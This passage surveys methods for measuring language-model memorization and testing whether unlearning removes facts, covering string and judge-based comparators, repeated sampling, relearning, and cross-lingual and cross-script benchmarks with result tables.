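The baseline is still imperfect and could lead the test to undercount or overcount memorized functions. Some of the code had also appeared in the earlier stage of OLMo's training, so the reference model may have memorized functions that the test then excluded. StarCoder's reference model had already trained on the collection that supplied the Python files, which may partly explain the low rate there. But the later stage contained much more than the tested functions and may have made the target model better at programming in general, so some of what looks like memory could be improved skill. The test also misses some partial leakage,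 because a model that leaks half of a function's rules would fail the 80% requirement.

#### Cheaper substitutes for running the code

An agent took an average of two minutes (Python) to five minutes (Rust) per function, so 5,000 Python functions would take about a week of agent time. Meeus and colleagues therefore checked whether faster comparators could predict the execution results on one of the Python data sets. With every comparator set to a 1% false-positive rate, the best LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a prompt the researchers wrote, identified 68% of the functionally equivalent versions. The text measures identified 26–29%. Embedding similarity and measures of code structure did better than chance but fell well short of the judge.

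The prompt mattered more than the judge. With other prompts, the same Sonnet model caught as few as 37%, less than the 45–60% that an older open model caught.

Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, many flags can be false when real matches are rare. Only 1.97% of the functions in this data set were functionally equivalent. Among 10,000 such functions, the judge would correctly flag about 134 of the 197 equivalent ones and wrongly flag about 98 others, so roughly two in five flags would be false. It would be sensible to have the judge screen everything and agents run only the code it flags. This would remove the false alarms with modest extra work, but it would still miss the third of real matches that the judge didn't flag.

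### Evidence that wording still matters most

*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) examines which kinds of repetition in the training data make a model memorize a passage. Its findings point away from a conclusion that the results above might suggest, namely that models mainly store meanings and that string-based tests measure the wrong thing.

The researchers generated canaries of 100 tokens each and flipped a coin to decide whether each one went into the training data. With each included canary, they inserted several altered copies. After training, they used a membership inference attack, which guesses from the model's token probabilities whether a text was in its training data. The better the attack distinguished included canaries from excluded ones, the more strongly the model had memorized them. They repeated the experiment with exact copies,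 which let them express the effect of one altered copy as a fraction, ρ, of the effect of one exact copy.

| Altered copy | Worth, in exact copies (ρ) |
|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced with plausible words | 0.65 |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 15 of 100 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

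These figures are for GPT-Neo 1.3B. A copy with 15 random words in it, which hardly makes sense, strengthened memorization more than any of the paraphrases did. Among the paraphrases, GPT-4o's kept the most of the original wording and had the largest effect, while Llama's kept the least and had the smallest. Shilov and colleagues conclude that memorization is mostly syntactic, that is, it depends more on shared tokens than on shared meaning.

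That supports near-verbatim criteria more than exact ones, since lightly edited copies contribute so much to memorization. Such copies can also limit how much developers reduce memorization by deleting duplicates from their training data. In SlimPajama, a large public collection whose makers had already removed near-identical documents, passages with 1,000 exact copies had roughly 4,000 further copies that differed by no more than 14 edits. A common rule that deletes repeated runs of 50 tokens would leave many of these looser copies in place.

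The study counts less clearly against semantic tests of a model's output. The attack measured how well the model recognized a canary's exact wording, so a model that had learned the content from paraphrases and could state it in other words might still score low. The models were also small by current standards, with one to three billion parameters, and were trained on the canaries in additional training after the main run. The researchers say the balance could differ in larger models trained from scratch.

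The code experiments suggest that the form of output a tester looks for does matter. Meeus and colleagues counted how many similar functions the training data contained for each Python function they tested. Functions that the larger OLMo model reproduced near-verbatim had on average 4.8 textual near-duplicates, against 0.2 for functions it didn't reproduce. Functions that it reproduced only in behavior had few textual near-duplicates (0.9) but 83 semantic ones, against 14. The kind of duplication in the training data thus matched the kind of copying in the output. This is a correlation, and common kinds of logic may also be easier to write without memory, but it fits both studies. If it holds up, deleting textual duplicates will reduce the memorization that string tests detect but have little effect on the memorization they miss.

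*Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy*, a 2025 conference paper, found that better verbatim memorization does not necessarily lead to more leakage of personal data, although researchers often treat a high rate of it as a sign that a model will leak. The paper's experiments trained models on invented biographies containing personal details, trained them to follow instructions, and then tried to extract the details through chat. Extraction was easier from models that were better at processing what they had learned, even if they were smaller, and some kinds of detail were easier to extract than others.

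The likely reason is that a model needs only the next words to continue a biography, but to answer a question about someone's birthplace, it has to retrieve one fact from the middle of a text and state it in a new sentence. The finding doesn't support string matching as a measure of privacy risk, but a better way to compare outputs with the training text wouldn't help either, because a tester who wants to know what a chatbot will disclose has to ask it questions.

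### Mitigations that change the form of the copy

Developers usually judge a method for reducing memorization by how far the exact-match rate falls. This can be misleading for a method like MemFree, which directly blocks the exact matches that the test counts. Methods that never look at the output text can have the same problem to a lesser degree.

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) introduces one such method, a form of activation steering. Activations are the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text. A detector checks them for a pattern associated with recall. When the pattern is strong enough, the program shifts the activations to make the memorized token less probable, without changing the model's weights.

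The researchers tested several strengths of steering on Pythia 2.8B, an open model, using passages from its training data. They counted exact reproductions and, as a rough proxy for paraphrased copies, inexact outputs with an embedding similarity above 0.8 to the original. The last column adds the two counts.

| Steering strength | Exact | Similar but not exact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 30.7% | 84.2% |
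| 1 | 24.8% | 35.6% | 60.4% |
| 3 | 14.1% | 29.9% | 44.0% |
| 30 | 4.6% | 19.8% | 24.4% |

Weak steering reduced exact reproduction, but the share of similar outputs rose from 30.7% to 35.6%, evidently because some memorized passages lost only their exact wording. This rise was small compared with the 24-percentage-point drop in the combined share of exact and similar outputs. However, the combined share fell by only 28% in relative terms, while an exact-match test would show a 54% reduction. Stronger steering lowered both kinds of output.

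The similarity figures probably overstate the copying that remains. Two texts that continue the same prefix will often be about the same subject, and their embeddings can be close for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues say that their proxy can't separate leaked content from legitimate similarity. Running the same prompts through a model that never saw the passages would show how much similarity to expect without memory. (Other researchers have used embeddings to look for leaked alignment data, the examples that teach a model how to behave, and the same difficulty arises there.)

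In the paper's main experiment on the same model, strong steering reduced the memorization rate from 52.9% to 6.9%, but it also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts new text, by 30%.

Besides missing reworded text, a test can miss a leak by counting only complete records. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 invented customer records, each with an email address, a phone number and an account number. They counted a record as extracted only if all three appeared in the output. When the training data contained eight copies of each record, strong steering reduced the extraction rate from 100% to 84%, but the model still output all 100 email addresses.

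## Testing whether unlearning removed the answer

An unlearning test needs a retain set as well as a forget set. The retain set contains questions about things the model should still know, often on closely related subjects, and the tester scores the treated model on both sets. Without a retain set, a ruined model would appear to have unlearned successfully. Gradient ascent, the simplest removal method, trains a model to make the forget-set text less probable. In one experiment in *Unlearning That Lasts*, it reduced forget-set accuracy to 0%, but retain-set accuracy also fell to 0% because the model could no longer write usable text.

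Unlearning aims to match a model that never trained on the forget set, so testers compare the treated model with such a reference model where they can. Researchers can build the reference with little compute if they taught the model the facts themselves. They fine-tune one copy of a base model on all the facts and another, the reference, on the retain set alone. For facts the model learned in its main training, they would have to repeat that training without the forget set, which developers hope to avoid by unlearning.

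### What the benchmarks score

TOFU has 20 questions about each of its 200 fictional authors. In a common version, the model must forget 20 authors (400 questions) and keep the other 180. Besides ROUGE, TOFU uses the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities that the model gives to a right and a wrong answer. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared software framework for unlearning tests, define it this way:

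truth ratio = p(correct answer) / (p(correct answer) + p(wrong answer))

In this test, the correct answer is a paraphrase of the reference answer, and the wrong one has a similar structure. A model with no preference between the two scores 0.5. The model doesn't have to write an answer, so its wording can't affect the score.

MUSE tests whether a model has forgotten news articles or books. To test verbatim memory, it has the model continue a passage from the text, and to test factual memory, it asks questions about the content. MUSE scores both with ROUGE, which measures word overlap, even though the second test is about facts rather than wording. This is less of a problem because the reference answers to MUSE's questions are usually a single word or a short phrase. TOFU's reference answers are full sentences, so ROUGE also gives credit for matching the sentence pattern.

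RWKU tests whether unlearning removes a model's knowledge of up to 100 real celebrities. It uses fill-in-the-blank items, ordinary questions and adversarial prompts that include rephrasings and some translations. Its usual metric is again ROUGE. Because the knowledge comes from pretraining, training a reference model without it would take a lot of compute.

WMDP contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The score is accuracy, and the model's answer is the letter to which it assigns the highest probability. Letters are easy to compare, but they can misrepresent what the model knows. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leak@k* that a model may choose the wrong letter and still reveal dangerous information in its explanation. They also found that a score near chance can conceal damage to the model. After unlearning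 with NPO, a method that trains the model to treat forget-set answers as unwanted, a model had 26% accuracy on the biology questions, about what guessing would give. But when the researchers added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and its free-form answers were gibberish.

### Replacing ROUGE with a judge

*Unlearning That Lasts* replaces ROUGE with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's whole reply, and marks the reply correct or incorrect, with particular attention to names, dates and numbers. If the model declines to answer but mentions the name it was supposed to forget, the judge marks the reply correct.

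The researchers compared the judge and ROUGE-L with human verdicts on 360 replies to forget-set questions. The judge agreed closely with the humans, but ROUGE-L agreed poorly. All six raters reached the same verdict on 96.7% of the replies, so the verdicts depended little on who was rating. However, the raters saw the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Using a different judge prompt or a newer Gemini model changed the measured accuracy by at most one percentage point.

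One of the paper's examples also shows how much ROUGE depends on the way software prepares the text. In this example, the reference is "The capital of France is Paris."

| Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-L recall in the paper | Ignoring capitals and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is the capital of France." | Yes | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| "Of France, Paris is the capital." | Yes | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| "The capital of France is Marseille." | No | 0.83 | 0.83 |

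The scores in the third column match those from a program that treats "The" and "the" as different words. Cleaning the text first raises the scores of both correct answers, but the wrong answer still scores highest.

However, replacing ROUGE with the judge had a modest effect on results for RWKU's original questions. The table shows the ROUGE and judge scores on those questions, then the judge scores when the researchers also tried many versions of each question. ROUGE measures average overlap and the judge score is the share of correct answers, so the columns are only roughly comparable. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, and DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal to the forget-set answer.

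| Removal method | ROUGE (%) | Judge, original question (%) | Judge, any of many versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (mild setting) | 34.6 | 40.5 | 68.7 |
| GradDiff | 1.6 | 0.0 | 22.1 |
| DPO | 19.6 | 28.2 | 42.0 |
| NPO | 22.3 | 24.4 | 50.4 |

Most of the increase came from asking more questions. With GradDiff, the judge found no correct answers to the original questions, but when the researchers reworded them, the model answered more than a fifth correctly.

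### Asking in many ways

Dorna and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which simple paraphrasing raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold. *Unlearning That Lasts* introduces a benchmark, Less Prominent Facts, to test rewording systematically. Its forget set has 100 questions about five historical events. The answers are specific enough to be hard to guess, such as the number of seconds into its flight when the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart (73) and the name of the first person executed in the Salem witch trials (Bridget Bishop).

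Three language models wrote five paraphrases of each question, 15 in all. The researchers asked each paraphrase once by itself and once after three retain-set questions with their answers, which encourage the model to answer and not refuse. That makes 30 attempts per fact, and the model passes only if it fails every time:

forget-set accuracy = questions with at least one correct answer / all questions

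This procedure raised the measured accuracy of unlearned models by up to 43 percentage points compared with asking each question once. The largest rise was for RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal processing of the forget-set text. But accuracy also rose by 31 points, from about 45% to 76%, for the original Llama 3.2 3B model, which had not undergone unlearning.

The original model had not been through unlearning, so its rise in accuracy cannot be a sign of failed unlearning. A single question misses many facts that even an ordinary model can state, and some of the rise after unlearning must have the same cause. A tester should therefore put the original model through the same 30 attempts and compare the two results. Measured this way, RMU still reduced accuracy from 76% to 12% after a longer run that included paraphrased training questions.

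Part of the rise could also be luck. If a model that has never encountered a fact guesses it correctly 2% of the time, and its guesses are independent, it has about a 45% chance of being right at least once in 30 attempts. Real guesses are less independent, since a model tends to give similar answers to similar questions, but the problem remains and is severe for yes-or-no questions. TOFU contains many of these, which is one reason the researchers wrote new questions. Errors by the judge accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers, then over 30 independent verdicts per fact it would mark about a quarter of the forgotten facts as remembered.

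Only a reference model that never read about Salem could show how often guessing succeeds, and nobody has such a version of Llama. The 0% scores that some methods received don't measure this rate either. JensUn, the removal method the paper introduces, trains the model to reply "No idea" to forget-set questions, and a model that always gives that reply never guesses.

More kinds of question would probably have added little on this benchmark. Adding fill-in-the-blank versions and questions that gave away the start of the answer raised measured accuracy by one point for one method and not at all for the others.

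### Drawing many answers to one question

A tester can also keep the question fixed and sample many answers. Most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, which shows only one answer per question. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore score the most revealing of k sampled answers:

leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, …, S_k)

Each S is the score, from 0 to 1, that a comparator gives to one answer. To estimate this, the researchers draw n = 200 answers per question and average over every possible selection of k. If the comparator gives only 0 or 1 and c of the n answers reveal the fact, the estimate is

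leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of the 200 answers reveal the fact, leak@1 is 0.01 but leak@128 is 0.87.

The researchers chose the comparator to suit the reference answers. They used an entailment model for TOFU's full sentences and ROUGE recall for MUSE's keywords. For MUSE, they rejected the entailment model because it gives no credit for a partly correct answer, and they rejected embedding similarity because a long reply can resemble a short reference answer even when it lacks the keyword.

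On TOFU, with temperature 1 and no restriction on which tokens the model could draw, the results were as follows:

| Model | leak@1 | leak@16 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| After GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| After NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| After BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| After RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Reference, never trained on the forget set | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |

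The reference model (last row) reached 0.622 without having seen any of the facts, so most of NPO's 0.745 doesn't require memory. NPO closed about half of the gap between the original and the reference at 128 samples, and about two-thirds at one sample. It therefore failed only partly, although its score would look like near-total failure without the reference for comparison. BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO, scored 0.552, which is below the reference model and so isn't evidence of remaining knowledge.

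The same problem affects a question in MUSE's news set about which number will replace bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. The answer is 669. Under greedy decoding, the model treated with NPO wrote something irrelevant, but at least one of 64 sampled answers contained 669. A sampled answer from the reference model also contained it, presumably because a new route number is often close to the old one.

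Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, RULE, repeatedly samples the model's answers and adds the revealing ones to the forget set. The resulting model's leak@128 is 0.041, far below the reference model's score. This is good if the developer wants nobody to obtain the answer, even by luck, but less good if the model should behave as though it had never seen the data, because an unusual inability to guess the answer may reveal what the developer removed.

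Dorna and colleagues found a similar conflict when they ranked eight removal methods on TOFU. GradDiff scored 0.97 for forgetting, against 0.31 for the reference model, but its privacy score was only 0.003. The privacy score measures how closely a model resembles the reference model under membership inference attacks. Including it in the ranking moved GradDiff from first place to last.

Leakage also depends on top-p, a decoding setting that limits sampling to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. On TOFU, drawing more answers increased leakage only slightly when p was 0.2, even at temperature 1. When p was 1, leakage rose with the number of answers, even at temperature 0.2. A company that serves a model can restrict top-p, but someone who has downloaded the weights can choose any value.

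### Knowledge that returns after more training

Some facts remain in the weights even though they don't appear in any of the answers. *Unlearning That Lasts* tests for these by relearning, which means training the model further after unlearning and then asking again. The researchers trained it on 200 general-knowledge questions unrelated to the forget set, so this training could not have taught it the missing answers.

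Accuracy on the forget set rose from 2% to 51% for GradDiff, and from 1% to 40% for a method that trains toward a refusal using a different loss function, KL divergence. It rose much less for RMU (12% to 14%) and JensUn (0% to 3%). Training on the retain set, which covers related subjects, raised JensUn's accuracy to 23%, but it stayed at 3% when the original unlearning run was twice as long.

The first scores already used an LLM judge and 30 attempts per fact, so a better comparator would not have found these answers. GradDiff had mostly stopped the model from stating the facts but had not removed whatever allowed it to recover them.

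### Which scores separate knowing from not knowing

The human ratings show how often a comparator is right about a single reply. Dorna and colleagues instead tested whether a score can be used to distinguish a model that has the knowledge from one that doesn't. They trained 30 small Llama models on TOFU's forget-set facts and 30 without them, and calculated 12 scores for each model.

The training data varied so that a score could not succeed just by detecting familiar wording. Some of the 30 models with the knowledge learned it from paraphrased answers or from biographies in continuous prose. Some of the models without it trained on wrong answers to the same questions or on biographies of unrelated celebrities.

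The measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores separate the models no better than chance, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. ROUGE reached 0.79, a paraphrased version of it 0.89, and the truth ratio 0.95, the highest of the 12 metrics. Extraction Strength, which requires the model to reproduce the end of the reference answer exactly, reached 0.92.

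The researchers also tested whether a verdict of successful unlearning still held after two further changes to the model. First, they quantized it by rounding its weights to four bits, which adds no knowledge and so should not raise the score. Separately, they trained it briefly on the forget set. An unlearned model should learn that set no faster than the reference model does. If it learns faster, it probably still had knowledge that the score did not reflect.

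Extraction Strength scored highest overall (0.85) when the researchers combined these checks with the AUC. The truth ratio dropped to 0.73 because many of the models it had passed recovered the facts quickly. ROUGE scored 0.70.

### Why an exact measure can win

To calculate Extraction Strength, the tester gives the model the question and the first few tokens of the reference answer, and finds the shortest opening from which greedy decoding completes the rest exactly:

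Extraction Strength = 1 − (answer tokens supplied / all answer tokens)

The score is 1 if the model writes the whole answer from the question alone, and 0 if it never completes the answer, no matter how much of it the tester supplies.

In the earlier example of the invented novelist Mara Lindqvist, the reference answer is "Her father was a beekeeper", and each word counts as one token. A model that has learned this fact might answer "He kept bees", while a model never trained on it might answer "Her father was a teacher".

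| Model | Own answer | ROUGE-L recall | After "Her father was a" | Extraction Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the fact | "He kept bees" | 0 | "beekeeper" | 0.2 |
| Doesn't know it | "Her father was a teacher" | 0.8 | "teacher" | 0 |

Extraction Strength ranks the two models correctly, and ROUGE reverses them. Extraction Strength probably works because the tester supplies the predictable words, so the model doesn't lose points for its own phrasing or gain them for the sentence pattern. The exact match then applies mainly to the part of the sentence that carries the fact. Searching for "4417" in the gate example worked for a similar reason.

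The word order of the reference answer matters. If the answer were "Beekeeping was her father's trade", the tester would give away the fact by supplying the first word, and a model without that information might still complete the sentence. The tester must also be able to write the beginning of the model's reply, which some commercial chatbots don't allow.

These results are compatible with the poor agreement between ROUGE and human raters. A score that is often wrong about individual replies can still separate two models when averaged over 400 questions, because some errors cancel out and others, such as credit for common sentence patterns, affect both models. An average may be enough to compare removal methods, but not for someone who has asked a company to erase a home address and needs a correct verdict on that one fact.

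### Later comparisons

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, extended the comparison to 20 scores and tested their stability on 150 unlearned models. Their own score, which came first, looks inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes its activations to the next, and the method copies activations from one model into another:

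1. The tester feeds the question and the reference answer to the original model and records the probability of the answer's key words, such as a name or a book title.
2. At one layer, the tester replaces the activations that predict those words with the reference model's activations. If the probability falls sharply, that layer holds knowledge that the reference model lacks.
3. The tester repeats the replacement with the unlearned model's activations. An equally large fall means that the knowledge is gone from that layer, and no fall means that it is still there.

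The score for a layer is the fall in step 3 divided by the fall in step 2 (both in log-probability), limited to between 0 and 1. The final score is an average over the layers that hold the knowledge, giving more weight to those that hold more of it. As a check, the researchers scored models that had never seen 10% or 50% of the forget set. For the smallest model they tested, the scores were 0.15 and 0.50, close to the true shares.

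The method can detect knowledge that a model still has but no longer expresses. One model had learned to answer "I don't know" to forget-set questions. Its score of 0.62 on yes-or-no questions indicated that much of the knowledge was gone, but its score was below 0.05 on questions about names, titles and other details. The tester needs the weights of both the original and the unlearned model, and a reference model to calibrate the scale. Without the reference model, the ranking of the 150 models stayed almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.994), but the scores no longer had a fixed meaning.

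In *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) used a privacy benchmark to compare 13 scores on a model that handles images and text. BLEU ranked first and ROUGE-L second. For each comparison, the table shows the AUC before the slash and the overall score after it.

| Score | Dorna and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.79 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.46 | 0.87 / 0.92 |
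| BLEU | not tested | not tested | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 / 0.73 | 0.95 / 0.54 | 0.81 / 0.90 |
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.88 | not tested |
| Activation patching | not tested | 0.97 / 0.95 | not tested |

ROUGE's overall score ranges from 0.46 to 0.92, mainly because its results differed when the researchers retrained the models on the forget set. With Lee and colleagues' models, ROUGE rose much faster during retraining in the unlearned models than in the reference model. In the image-and-text comparison, it rose hardly any faster. The AUC varies less, so it is a better guide to how well ROUGE detects knowledge in general.

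According to the image-and-text comparison, BLEU and ROUGE may depend on how closely the generated answers follow the wording of the reference answers. A model that learned its facts by fine-tuning on a benchmark will often repeat the benchmark's phrasing, which favors string scores. This is less likely if the model learned the same facts from many web pages.

The three comparisons show that the wording of a reference answer can be useful if the tester focuses on the words that state the fact. Even activation patching uses those words, since it measures the probability of the exact name or title in the reference answer. None of the comparisons included an LLM judge, so they don't show that string scores are better than semantic ones.

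## Testing unlearning in other languages and scripts

Most of the tests in the previous section used English questions. A model may pass such a test and still state the fact to somebody who asks in German. The usual procedure for testing several languages has five steps:

1. Translate the questions and reference answers in the forget and retain sets, and check the translations.
2. Ask the original model every question in every language and record its scores.
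3. Unlearn the forget set in one language.
4. Ask the treated model the same questions in every language.
5. Score each reply against the reference answer, and compare the result with the score from step 2.

Repeating steps 3 to 5 for each language gives a grid that shows how far unlearning in one language carries over to the others.

### Facts taught in one language

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated the TOFU questions about fictional authors into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught the facts to an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, usually in one language at a time. They then used DPO to train it to refuse questions about two of the 200 authors, and repeated each experiment with five different forget sets.

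Their comparator was a multilingual entailment model. For a reply g and a reference answer r, it estimates the probability that the second text follows from the first (P_E), that it contradicts the first (P_C), or that neither is true (P_N):

score = [P_E(g, r) + P_E(r, g)] / 2 × [1 − P_C(g, r)] × [1 − P_N(g, r)]

An equivalent answer scores close to 1, and a refusal or a wrong answer scores close to 0. A correct reply that adds details scores only about 0.5, because "Her father was a beekeeper in Malmö" implies "Her father was a beekeeper", but not the reverse. The score can therefore understate how much a verbose model discloses.

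The table shows some of the results after unlearning in English, with scores multiplied by 100.

| Taught in | Asked in | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 93 | −90 | 3 |
| English | Chinese | 14 | −4 | 10 |
| German | German | 90 | −41 | 49 |
| Turkish | Turkish | 99 | −55 | 44 |
| Russian | Russian | 95 | −10 | 85 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 82 | 0 | 82 |
| All five languages | Chinese | 100 | −8 | 92 |

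The second row shows a floor effect, where a score can't fall far because it starts near zero. The model scored only 14 in Chinese before unlearning and 10 afterward, and this drop of 4 is smaller than its margin of error of 5. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about whether unlearning in English carried over to Chinese, though a tester who saw only the final 10 might conclude that it had.

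The German row is much more informative. The model's score fell from 90 to 49, so about half of what it could state in German remained. In the last row, the model had learned the facts in all five languages and still scored 92 in Chinese after unlearning in English. If the model had been tested only in English, the unlearning would have looked successful, because its English score fell from 95 to 7.

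Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning carries over best between languages that share a script or a language family. In these rows, the script seems to matter more. Turkish, which uses the Latin alphabet but isn't related to English, fell at least as far as German. Russian, which is distantly related to English but uses a different alphabet, fell by only 10.

A model can score low before unlearning even if it has the knowledge being tested. The English-taught model scored 11 when it answered German questions in German, but telling it to reply in English raised its score by 61 points. It evidently understood the questions and knew many of the answers but couldn't express them in German. This may explain why unlearning in English affected the Turkish-taught model so strongly, even though it had scored only 11 in English.

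The low scores also depend on the model. Gemma2-9B, taught the same facts in English, scored 86 in German before unlearning, so a tester can't use one model's baseline for another.

Xiang and colleagues also compared the model's activations before and after unlearning, and found that the changes were concentrated in the later layers, which turn content into words of a particular language. They conclude that unlearning mostly suppressed the answers and did not erase the knowledge. This agrees with the relearning experiments in the previous section, in which unrelated training brought back many answers.

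### Facts taught in many languages

Web training data may contain the same fact in several languages. The benchmark *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Shao, Jin and colleagues, September 2026) imitates this by training Llama 3.1 8B on facts in ten languages. The facts concern events after the model's release, such as Hurricane Helene. Each has a counterpart that the model should retain after unlearning, such as the same kind of fact about Hurricane Milton.

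In the main experiment, the researchers unlearned 500 facts in one language, repeated this for each of ten languages, and averaged the results. They also trained a reference model without the forget set. The table shows ROUGE-L F1 scores for four of the six removal methods. SimNPO is a variant of NPO.

| Model | Forget set, unlearned language | Forget set, other languages | Facts to keep, other languages |
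|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Reference, never taught the forget set | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| After gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| After GradDiff | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| After NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| After SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.43 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that forgetting carries over only partly to other languages, because scores are higher there than in the unlearned language. However, even those higher scores are below the reference model's 0.21, so the averages are not evidence of remaining knowledge. An LLM judge gave a similar result in a smaller test that used only English for unlearning. The last column shows that in the other languages the methods also destroyed much of the knowledge the model was supposed to keep, so some of the apparent forgetting there is probably general damage.

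Scores also differ widely between pairs of languages, which the averages don't show, and a tester can't infer the result in one direction from the result in the other. After GradDiff in Bengali, the model still scored 0.519 on English questions, far above the reference, whereas after GradDiff in English it scored 0.009 on Bengali questions.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to remove facts in one language and keep them in the others. None of the six methods succeeded. The average score in the other languages fell from 0.81 to 0.18 or less.

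#### Rewording the question and changing the reply language

Shao and colleagues also asked each question in three other wordings in the same language. On the forget set, the average score for the new wordings differed from the score for the original wording by −3.7 to +1.6 percentage points, so rewording rarely recovered a fact. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, rewording raised measured accuracy by up to 43 points. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because that test counted a fact as remembered if any of 30 attempts succeeded, and an average over three wordings can stay low even when one of them works.

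The model also had trouble with new wordings in general, probably because the researchers had trained it only on the original ones. Rewording lowered its scores by as much as 20.7 points on facts it was supposed to keep. Rewording would therefore recover fewer forgotten facts from such a model than from one that had learned them from varied text.

Forcing the model to reply in a different language from the question lowered the average forget-set score from 0.066 to 0.024. Scores on the facts the model was meant to keep also fell, so part of the drop came from the difficulty of answering in another language. The earlier study, by contrast, measured its 61-point gain before unlearning, on a model that had learned the facts only in English and was allowed to answer in English. A tester should therefore try the language in which the model learned the fact, if that language is known.

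#### Following each fact across languages

Average scores can't show whether the model fails on the same facts in every language. Suppose a model is asked the same questions in German and in Russian, and answers half of them correctly in each language. If it answers the same half both times, the other facts can't be retrieved in either language, but if it answers a different half each time, someone who asks in both languages can get every fact.

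The Knowledge Persistence Score, from Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, is designed to detect this. It takes the forget-set facts that a model gets wrong in language A and calculates how many it gets right in language B:

persistence from A to B = facts wrong in A but right in B / facts wrong in A

The score for A is the average over the other languages, and a lower score is better. In their experiment, the researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B about 200 invented people in eight languages, then unlearned some of them in all eight at once. They kept Spanish and Afrikaans out of both steps. With NPO, the average scores were as follows:

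| People in the forget set | Persistence in the other taught languages | Persistence in Spanish and Afrikaans |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 3% | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 0.31 | 0.15 |

When the forget set contained 3% of the people, a model that got a fact wrong in one language had, on average, a 37% chance of getting it right in another of the eight languages it was taught in, even though the unlearning had covered all of them.

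The score counts every wrong answer in A as forgotten, even if the model also got the question wrong before unlearning, a weakness related to the floor effect. With 3% of the people in the forget set, the score was 0.17 starting from English but 0.44 from Hebrew and Tamil. Unlearning may have been less consistent in those languages, or the model may never have answered as well in them. Counting only facts that the model had answered correctly in A before unlearning would separate the two explanations. The lower persistence in Spanish and Afrikaans is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the facts the model knew in those languages before unlearning.

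Lucky guesses can also raise the score. In a pilot, Hwang and colleagues used a language model to generate the fictional people, and the same details, such as Canadian nationality, kept recurring. They then drew the details from long lists, which made guessing harder.

### One language in two scripts

Hindi speakers often type their language in Latin letters, and Chinese has a standard Latin spelling, pinyin. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) used a translated version of TOFU that covered English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with the last two in both native and Latin scripts. The forget set contained 10% of TOFU's fictional authors.

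Their test calculates the truth ratio, defined in the previous section, for each forget-set question instead of comparing written answers. A statistical test compares the treated model's ratios with those of a model trained only on the retain set. The treated model passes if the p-value is above 0.1, meaning the test finds no clear difference between the two models. The table shows p-values for UNLEARN, the researchers' own removal method, which subtracts the part of the weights associated with the forget set.

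| Unlearned in | Asked in | Llama 3 | Aya 23 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Spanish | 0.197 | 0.248 | 0.204 |
| English | Hindi, native script | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.085 |
| English | Hindi, Latin letters | 0.174 | 0.149 | 0.095 |
| Hindi, native script | English | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Hindi, Latin letters | English | 0.112 | 0.134 | 0.159 |

After unlearning in English, Llama 3 and Aya 23 passed in Latin-script Hindi but failed on the same facts in native-script Hindi. Unlearning in Latin-script Hindi also carried over to English in all three models, while unlearning in native-script Hindi did not. A likely reason is that Latin-script Hindi shares more tokens with English.

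Llama 4 narrowly failed in both scripts after unlearning in English, so the contrast doesn't appear in every model. A pass mark can also exaggerate a small difference, such as 0.095 versus 0.112. A failure doesn't always mean that knowledge remains, because the test measures any difference from the reference model, including damage. Unlearning in English reduced Llama 3's general performance by 31% in native-script Hindi and by 22% in Hindi written in Latin letters.

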